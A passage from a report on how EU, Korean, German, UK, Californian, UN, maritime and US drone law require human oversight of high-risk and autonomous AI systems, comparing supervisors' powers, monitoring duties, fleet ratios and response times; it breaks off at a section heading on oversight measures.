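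The permissive reading therefore fits the text better. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 generally requires a switch, and a gate only for remote biometric identification. A product in autonomous use can comply if somebody receives enough information to notice problems and can override its results and stop it. A product that nobody can stop would not comply, even if experts studied its records every week.

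A maker can't treat this as settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. A maker planning autonomous use would be wise to explain in the technical documentation why its chosen measures are commensurate with the product's risks, and why case-by-case review would not make the product safer. It could support this explanation with a calculation like the break-even one in the previous section.

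### From the provider's design to the deployer's staff

Article 26 covers deployers, who use what the provider supplies under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

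The provider's instructions link the two articles. If the provider identifies a measure for the deployer under Article 14, the deployer has to carry it out, though it remains free to organise its own staff and resources. A provider that writes "a dermatologist must confirm every discharge" in the instructions rules out autonomous use for its customers, even if Article 14 would otherwise have allowed it. If the provider leaves that sentence out, the deployer must still assign someone to oversee the product, even when the product is certified for autonomous use.

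The authority that Article 26 requires corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and the competence and training it requires correspond to epistemic access. The article is less specific about self-control and intentions. The word "support" could cover reasonable shifts and protection for a nurse who suspends an expensive product, but a deployer could also take it to mean only a help desk.

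If a deployer has reason to believe that the product may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. For this duty to work, the overseer needs the right to switch the product off without first persuading management. The section on monitoring returns to the provider's own monitoring and incident-reporting duties under Articles 72 and 73.

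A 2026 amendment weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them only to support the development of that literacy, and states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The amendment did not change Article 26, so a general online course on AI may satisfy Article 4 without giving an overseer the competence that Article 26 requires.

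### Who checks the provider's work

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. This procedure, called "internal control", involves no notified body and applies to systems in points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and the justice system. The steps, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, require the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check its design and development process. A hiring system can therefore complete its conformity assessment without anyone outside the provider observing whether recruiters can catch its errors.

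This is a lawful form of certification, and a conscientious provider may test more thoroughly than a hurried outside assessor. But a buyer who wants to reduce supervision because of a CE mark should ask who did the assessment and what they tested. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to points 2 to 8, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

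Providers of biometric systems, which are listed in point 1 of Annex III, however, can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to the standard are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, the provider must go to a notified body.

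The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest, including the one on human oversight. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters because "effectively overseen" is vague, and the oversight standard will do much to define it in practice.

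Even a finished standard may not make oversight easy to assess. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that assessors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy with checklists and thresholds, much as they do for other software, but that these methods do not suit effective human oversight. An assessor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment with people to find out whether a tired operator would press it in time. The EU's data protection supervisor also warns that when lawmakers base rules on simplistic assumptions about oversight, they can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties and weaken the safeguard (EDPS, 2025).

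A system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers of systems that keep learning in use can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in the original documentation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

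*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because of the missing standards. According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Some secondary accounts differ, including the European Parliament's own timeline, which gives 29 May as the adoption date.

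Under the Omnibus, high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gained time. That is a fair description of the oversight rules for hiring or credit systems, because Article 14 did not change, but the Omnibus changed a good deal for machinery.

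Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I must comply with the AI Act directly. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the sector's own rules are supposed to incorporate the rest. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment were in Section B from the start. The Omnibus moved machinery there too, because lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation, which already provides for a human "supervisory function" over autonomous mobile machines.

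| Product | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring or credit software | Yes | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification | Yes, with the two-person check | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied the relevant standards in full |
| Diagnostic software that needs a notified body | Yes | 2 August 2028 | A notified body, as part of the medical device assessment |
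| Warehouse vehicle with AI as a safety component | No, but machinery law must reflect its requirements | By 2 August 2028 | Depends on the Machinery Regulation |
| Driverless car | No | Set by vehicle law | The vehicle approval authority |

The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and ensure a consistent level of protection. The Omnibus also lists the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents among the provisions to carry over. It does not list Article 26, so a warehouse operator will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer with authority to intervene. Anyone specifying a warehouse vehicle will have to look for that duty in machinery law, workplace safety law or the contract.

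A transitional rule may matter more to existing products than the new dates. If a provider lawfully places even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, although few software makers keep a design unchanged that long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

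### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but in December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them to Section B as part of a separate reform of the EU's medical device rules. Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 would then no longer apply directly to a skin-cancer tool or a retinal screening program. EMSA, the medical students' association, objects to changes of this kind.

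Supporters of the move reasonably complain that a device maker must satisfy two long regulations at once, and that the notified bodies it depends on need designation under both. The Omnibus eases some of this by allowing a single application for designation where device law provides for one. Bodies already notified under product laws may also assess AI requirements for now if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

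The case against the move is that device law requires makers to reduce risks and to design for the people who will use the device, but has no article on human oversight as such. The European Union's lawmakers themselves wrote in the preamble to the Omnibus that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", by addressing risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. If Parliament and Council do move medical devices, the effect on oversight will depend on what the Commission has to carry over. For machinery, they required rules that "reflect" the AI Act and set a deadline. An instruction only to take the Act "into account" would give much weaker protection.

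Oversight duties for medical AI could also shrink without that reform. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it may limit particular AI Act requirements, including Article 14, for Section A products. It can limit a requirement only where the product law gives equivalent or better protection. Since device law has no real counterpart to Article 14, the Commission would struggle to justify a broad exemption from it.

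### Decisions made solely by automated means

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

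Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a significant decision that is solely automated may use health data only with explicit consent, or for reasons of substantial public interest under a suitable law. Discharging a patient with a suspicious mole would very probably count as a significant decision, so a hospital that wants a program to do this needs one of those two grounds, even if the program complies with the AI Act. A driverless car's decision to brake is not normally about an identified person, so Article 22 rarely applies to it.

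Article 14 therefore tests whether people can oversee the system, while Article 22 tests whether a person took a real part in the decision. On-call supervision may meet the first test without helping to meet the second. The exceptions in Article 22 also support the permissive reading of Article 14. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and those exceptions would mean little in high-risk fields if Article 14 prohibited every decision without a human reviewer.

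Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By that reasoning, a clinic could not avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign whatever the program recommends.

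In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more plainly when automated decisions are allowed. Anyone relying on one of the exceptions should check the wording in force.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI to have people manage and supervise the system. This category includes medical devices, transport, hiring and loan assessment. The businesses must also manage risks, protect users, be able to explain results as far as is technically possible, and keep records of these measures.

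The Korean duty is much less specific than the European one. The Act doesn't list what overseers must be able to do, as Article 14 does, or require a system to halt in a safe state. It also has no general requirement for a person to approve each output, so autonomous use appears to be lawful if somebody supervises the system as a whole. Providers of high-impact AI need only make an effort to obtain certification in advance. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A maker that has prepared properly for Article 14 will probably meet most of Korea's oversight requirements, but compliance in Korea is poor evidence that a product would satisfy the European rules.

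## What sector laws require of vehicles, machines, ships and drones

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but leaves most of the detail to the provider. Laws for particular kinds of machine are more concrete because lawmakers had to reassign duties that older law gave to human operators, such as a car's driver or a ship's officers. They have to decide which duties the machine takes over, which pass to a person elsewhere, and whether that person has to watch the machine while it runs.

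Sector laws differ, and several are not yet binding. Germany's detailed rules have been in force for five years and are the closest legal model of a person who must respond but does not have to monitor the system.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021 and added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first national framework for level-four vehicles, which drive themselves within set limits and do not rely on a person to take over. The Act's definition covers a vehicle that can drive itself, with nobody at the controls, inside "a defined operating area" (translation by the Library of Congress, 2021). The government guide *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* (Bundesregierung) gives examples such as short-distance people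 movers, driverless runs between logistics centres and rural transport at off-peak times.

Before a vehicle may run, the Federal Motor Transport Authority has to approve it, the state authority has to approve the operating area, and the keeper has to register it for the road. The approved area is part of the product's operating conditions. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that adding even adjacent roads can amount to a new approval, with changes to every document. It wants a lighter procedure where the type of use and the safety concept stay the same. That seems reasonable for streets like those already approved, as long as the operator has to show that they are alike, because an adjacent street may have a tram line or a level crossing.

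The law calls the remaining human the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). Section 1d defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and release driving manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not steer. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a presentation by the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the starting points. It describes technical supervision as in line with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which was written for vehicles with drivers. Germany regulates remote driving separately. Remote drivers need their own qualifications, and both they and their equipment must be in Germany.

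The supervisor does not have to watch. Under section 1e(2), the vehicle must be able to handle the driving task in its operating area without a driver intervening and without the supervisor permanently monitoring the journey. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, puts it more loosely and says that the supervisor "must monitor the vehicle". A fleet manager who took that literally would hire people to stare at screens all day, which the statute does not ask for. Section 1f(2) lists what the supervisor must do:

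- When the vehicle proposes an alternative manoeuvre, she must assess it and release it, provided that the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
- When the vehicle signals that she should deactivate the autonomous function, she must do so without delay.
- She must assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures that road safety requires.
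- When the vehicle has put itself into the minimal risk condition, she must contact the passengers without delay and take the measures needed to make the scene safe.

Each duty begins when the vehicle sends a signal or stops, so the role is on-call supervision in the strict sense.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass it only by crossing a solid white line. Because crossing the line would break a traffic rule, the shuttle must first enter the minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a way round the lorry and sends the supervisor data for judging the proposal, such as camera pictures. If she approves the manoeuvre, the shuttle carries it out by itself.

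In other situations that the vehicle cannot resolve, section 1e(3) allows the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre herself. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and enter or stay in the minimal risk condition. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for such manoeuvres, because they cannot happen without her, and a switch for everything else, because the vehicle drives on unless she deactivates it.

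The law places more requirements on the vehicle than on the supervisor. The vehicle must obey traffic law and have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. It must recognise its own limits and stop safely when it reaches one. It must also stop safely at the edge of its operating area, after a technical fault, and when the radio link breaks or somebody interferes with it. It must immediately report any impairment to the supervisor.

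The law can set a loose standard for the supervisor's speed because the vehicle stops before requesting her help. She must act "without delay" (*unverzüglich*), which in German law means without culpable hesitation, and the Act sets no limit in seconds. The vehicle must also leave her enough time when it requests a manoeuvre or a deactivation. Whether she answers after five seconds or fifty hardly matters if the shuttle is standing in a lay-by, but it matters a great deal if the safest place the shuttle could reach was in front of a fire station.

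The weak point is that the supervisor depends largely on the vehicle to detect its own problems. If a car mistakes a flooded underpass for a wet road, it sends no signal, and nobody has a duty to discover the mistake in time. The approval of the vehicle and its operating area has to cover that risk. Section 1g allows some retrospective review, because it requires the keeper to store data, including positions and the times of deactivations, for events such as accidents, near-accidents and interventions by the supervisor. Of the four things that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs, the Act gives the supervisor ample causal power but limited epistemic access.

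The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but it does in effect limit the number by requiring a supervisor to contact the passengers of every stopped vehicle without delay. If the mobile network fails across a district, every vehicle there stops at about the same time. The keeper must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, so it needs enough staff to handle such an outage as well as normal operation.

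Industry's main objection is to the rule on who may be a technical supervisor. According to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, the supervisor must be a natural person who can intervene in an emergency. Bitkom wants companies to be allowed to hold the role too. It also objected, in its *Stellungnahme AFGBV* (2022), to a draft ordinance that required a technical degree or a qualification as a state-certified technician even from staff who only help monitor a large fleet. Dividing the work makes sense, because an engineer is better placed than most people to judge a fault signal but has no particular advantage in calming a passenger stuck in a tunnel. Employers can find the current qualification requirements in the ordinance in force, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament amended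 in May 2026.

The request to let companies act as supervisors is harder to judge. A company can organise shifts and pay damages, but only a person can be awake, attentive and familiar with a junction. If German law made the company responsible and still required a qualified, identifiable person on duty at every moment, oversight would suffer little. Without the requirement for a person on duty, a company could hold the role while nobody supervised the fleet.

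### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including Japan, the UK and the EU, recognise one another's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States but doesn't involve mutual recognition.

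The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July 2026, according to a depositary notice from the United Nations (2026). It counts as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of the notification, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. It covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle, according to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

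Makers must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes these as the regulation's two foundations. For the parallel global text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that makers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitor and report on vehicles after deployment.

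*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that the rules also cover vehicles without a fallback user, the person who must be ready to take over in less automated cars. The safety case for these vehicles therefore cannot rely on anyone being ready to drive. But the rules cover only product approval. Who works in the control room and how many vehicles each person oversees remain matters for national law. An operator with a UN-approved shuttle would still need a technical supervisor in Germany.

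### A licensed operator in the United Kingdom

Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. Before authorising a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can travel this way safely and legally. The Act's statement of safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

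A maker may well have remote staff watch the camera pictures during the first months, but under this definition it cannot count their monitoring as part of the case for authorisation, because the test assumes that nobody is watching.

For journeys when nobody in the vehicle can take control, the Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". The operator, normally an organisation, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This duty is wider than that of the German supervisor, who has to react to what the vehicle signals. The British operator could hardly excuse missing a problem by saying that the vehicle never reported it. The company behind the driving system may be the operator itself or leave the role to a taxi or bus company.

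The Act lets ministers create the licensing scheme by regulation, but does not itself set a number of vehicles per staff member or a response time. A company planning a British service therefore knows what type of duty to prepare for, but not yet its exact requirements. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services possible earlier under separate permits. The Act also changes who is responsible for offences and accidents, since there is no driver to prosecute.

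### Remote staff in California

Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in California for several years, so the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had experience to draw on when it adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as a comprehensive update, and a briefing for the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant change since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. The regulations also allow autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) on the state's roads. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, some provisions applied at once and others are being phased in, so an operator has to check the date of each.

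The rules distinguish between a remote driver, who drives the vehicle from elsewhere, and a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice while the automated system continues driving. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the regulations set licensing qualifications and training requirements for these staff. German law covers remote driving under separate rules, but a Californian company can use both kinds of staff in one service and needs to be clear at each moment which of the two is at work. An assistant who relies on a poor picture to confirm that the road is clear can contribute to a collision even though they are not driving.

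Under the 2018 rules, a company that tested without a driver had to continuously monitor the status of its vehicles and the communication link, and explain how it would do so for all of them. Software can do most of this monitoring. Following a vehicle's status on a fleet map is much less demanding than watching the road through its cameras, and without more detail, "continuous monitoring" in a contract could mean either.

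California sets deadlines for when a vehicle is in other people's way. A firefighter with a car parked across his hose, for example, cannot wait for a remote assistant to finish another case. The company has 30 seconds to answer a call from the emergency services. Under a state law that has applied since July 2026, it has two minutes to direct its fleet out of an area that those services have closed off electronically.

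The state does not set a ratio of vehicles to remote staff. According to Transport Topics, companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, and the DMV can respond with targeted restrictions on fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions. A company whose cars wait too long for help may therefore have to run fewer of them. The advantage is that the restrictions are based on actual performance, but they come only after a problem has appeared on public roads.

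### Mobile machines

A vehicle used only inside a warehouse comes under machinery law. According to an official note to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains how the 2026 Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. As a result, the Machinery Regulation is the main source of a maker's oversight duties.

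Annex III, in the consolidated text published by the European Union (2026), defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". The person responsible for supervising the machine, called the supervisor, uses a supervisory function. The annex defines this function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

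The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, not to steer it round a fallen pallet or make it work faster. The function must give her a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert her to current or impending situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need her intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

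Read together, these provisions require the connection and alarms to stay on at all times, but they do not require the supervisor to watch them constantly. The annex sets no response time and no maximum number of machines per supervisor. It requires a supervisory function only "where relevant", so a manufacturer that leaves it out should record why in the risk assessment.

The supervisor may give orders only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting a machine but awkwardly drafted, because read literally it also applies to stopping one. She would not be allowed to stop a vehicle whose camera had just failed. The obvious solution is for the machine to stop by itself when it loses the camera feed or a protective device fails, and a buyer should ask whether it does.

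People near the machine depend on the machine itself for their protection. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order, because a supervisor may react too late. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in the two seconds that an attentive supervisor might need to notice a worker stepping out and press stop. Most supervisors would take much longer, since the law does not require them to be watching.

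The regulation also partly determines who assesses a warehouse vehicle. If the vehicle's safety functions depend on machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, the regulation's own Annex I requires a notified body to assess it. If they use conventional laser scanners and fixed logic, the maker can often do the assessment, even if AI plans the vehicle's routes.

### Ships and the master's responsibility

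Stopping is a much worse fallback at sea than on land. A large ship needs a long distance to stop, and once stationary it can drift into a shipping lane or onto rocks. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, therefore keeps people much more closely involved in operations than the road and machinery rules do.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Its text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses "should" in nearly every provision. The code covers cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), countries will gather experience with the voluntary code, and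 the IMO expects to adopt a binding one by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, in every operating mode, and has the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. An owner who keeps two engineers aboard for maintenance must therefore keep a master aboard too to follow the code, which removes much of the saving from remote command.

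Someone also has to keep watch. The code allows remote operators to do this from the centre or share the watch with crew, provided that it is clear who is responsible for what. Remote operators must be qualified to at least the existing international standards for seafarers and trained in remote operation. The code states that operating a ship without any human interaction has its limits, so the people managing it should "always be able and prepared to take over", with ample time and enough information to do so. Watchkeeping tasks should also be designed to keep them attentive. The German and machinery rules largely avoid the problem of inattention because they do not require anyone to keep watch.

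For most functions, the master and remote operators act as a switch. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system, and give them control immediately. For the voyage plan, the master acts as a gate, and the navigation system should not be able to use a plan or any change to it until the master has verified and approved it. The code thus calls for human approval when there is time for it, before departure or a planned change of route, and lets the system adjust course continuously within limits set in advance.

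How the ship should respond to problems depends on its operational envelope, a description of what it can do and under which conditions. If one radar fails, the ship may be degraded but still within its envelope, and it can then continue operating. If it leaves the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operators. It should have more than one fallback state if the risk assessment calls for it, since holding position may suit open water but not a narrow channel. If the fallback state also fails, contingency plans apply. A ship that loses contact after a security incident should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure communication and control are restored.

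The code sets no fixed limit on how many ships a centre may handle, but the company cannot decide the number alone. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum staff required, including those ashore. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watches and other tasks, and every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. In the code's example, adding a second ship to a centre approved to control one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. Displays should sort alerts by ship, and an operator should be able to hand over alerts for selected ships to a colleague. During an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship in trouble until the emergency is over. The code does not expressly forbid one person from being master of two ships, but it is hard to see how that person could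 be dedicated to an emergency on one while remaining responsible for the other.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

American drone law is still written for one pilot flying one drone within sight. Under the rules known as Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this becomes a serious obstacle after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. Part 107 also prohibits one person from operating more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

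The proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine, but it is not yet law. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since July and was still there on 3 December. Anyone designing a service around the proposal should expect to check the service against the final text.

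The proposal splits the pilot's role in two. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety, compliance and training of the whole operation. A flight coordinator would oversee the flights and step in when necessary, using simple commands rather than a joystick. One coordinator could cover several aircraft. The proposal sets no universal ratio of aircraft to coordinators, but it limits the size of fleets flying under a permit, for example to 100 active aircraft for parcel delivery and 25 for aerial surveying. Larger operations would need a certificate, which involves closer FAA scrutiny. A fleet limit restrains a company's total exposure, but unless other conditions prevent it, the company could still assign all 100 aircraft to one coordinator.

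The drone itself would have to fly its route and keep clear of other aircraft. The most disputed part concerns aircraft that the drone may be unable to detect. Ryan reports that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would, in some circumstances, have to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of a crop-spraying plane could then have to avoid a small object that she will probably never see, and the coordinator could not warn her because it would receive no signal from her plane. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation on this point, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

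### How much watching, and how many machines

All these regimes give the machine the tasks that a distant person would perform too late, such as braking for a pedestrian or keeping clear of an obstacle. They differ on human monitoring mainly because the machines' safe states differ. A warehouse vehicle can stop within a metre or so, and standing still harms nobody. A car can usually stop, though not always in a good place. A ship may have no condition that stays safe for long without human help, so its rules call for someone to keep watch. Makers of other products can likewise ask how long their product could remain in its safe state before somebody had to act. A screening program that has suspended itself might be able to stay that way for several days.

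These laws are weaker on how many machines one person may oversee. A fixed cap, like the single aircraft in Part 107, is easy to enforce, but the right number depends on how often the machines need help, how long each request takes and how many requests could arrive together. A cap that suits one year's software will be wrong for the next. Germany sets no cap and leaves the number to the company, which saves wages if it sets the number too high. Approving a particular centre with a particular plan, as the MASS Code does, suits a new technology better, though a regulator with hundreds of fleets to approve might struggle to do it. Where the law doesn't cover this, a buyer can write a maximum waiting time into the contract, which protects passengers more directly than a ratio does.

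The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rules and status | Who the person is | What the person must be able to do | Must the person watch? | Machines per person | Response time | What the machine must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, in force | Technical supervisor, a natural person | Deactivate the vehicle, release or specify manoeuvres, contact passengers | No | No limit | "Without delay" | Drive lawfully, recognise its limits, stop safely if the link fails |
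| UN Regulation on automated driving, adopted but not in force | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law | Drive without unreasonable risk, with no fallback user where the design has none |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, operator scheme awaiting regulations | Licensed operator, normally an organisation | Detect problems and respond to them | Not with a view to immediate intervention | Not set in the Act | Not set in the Act | Travel safely and legally without a monitor |
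| California DMV regulations, in force in stages | Remote driver or remote assistant | Drive from elsewhere, or advise the vehicle | A remote driver must while driving | No fixed ratio, but the DMV can limit the fleet | 30 seconds for calls from emergency services | Drive itself unless a remote driver takes over |
| EU Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 | Supervisor | Stop, start, or move the machine to a safe state | Not permanently | No limit | None set | Perform all safety functions, and stay in a protected zone or detect people |
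| IMO MASS Code, voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Master, with remote operators | Approve the voyage plan, override, take over | Yes, somebody must keep a watch | Approved for each centre | "Ample time" to take over, immediate override | Navigate within its envelope and enter a fallback state outside it |
| US Part 108, proposed only | Flight coordinator, under an operations supervisor | Oversee flights and intervene | Oversees flights without seeing the aircraft | Several, with limits on fleets under permits | No general figure | Fly the route and avoid other aircraft |

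## Choosing oversight measures and building the stop

Sector laws settle many design choices for cars and ships, but the maker of a diagnostic program has less to go on until the European standards bodies finish their standard on human oversight. The current draft, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to the German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The British entry, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market.

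The final text could follow quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI Act standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that one of these measures allows publication without a further formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Until the final text is published, the clauses and their numbering may change. In February 2026, VDE, a German engineering association, still expected human oversight to share Part 1 with logging and transparency (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). A buyer who finds "EN 18229" in a supplier's documents should ask which part and which draft the supplier used.

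ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are preparing a similar document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It is a Draft International Standard whose enquiry closed on 16 February 2026, and no final version has appeared. As its title indicates, it offers guidance on human control and monitoring, for ISO/IEC's usual audience of organisations of every type. Following it may improve a design, but does not create the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised European standard.

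### Three kinds of measure

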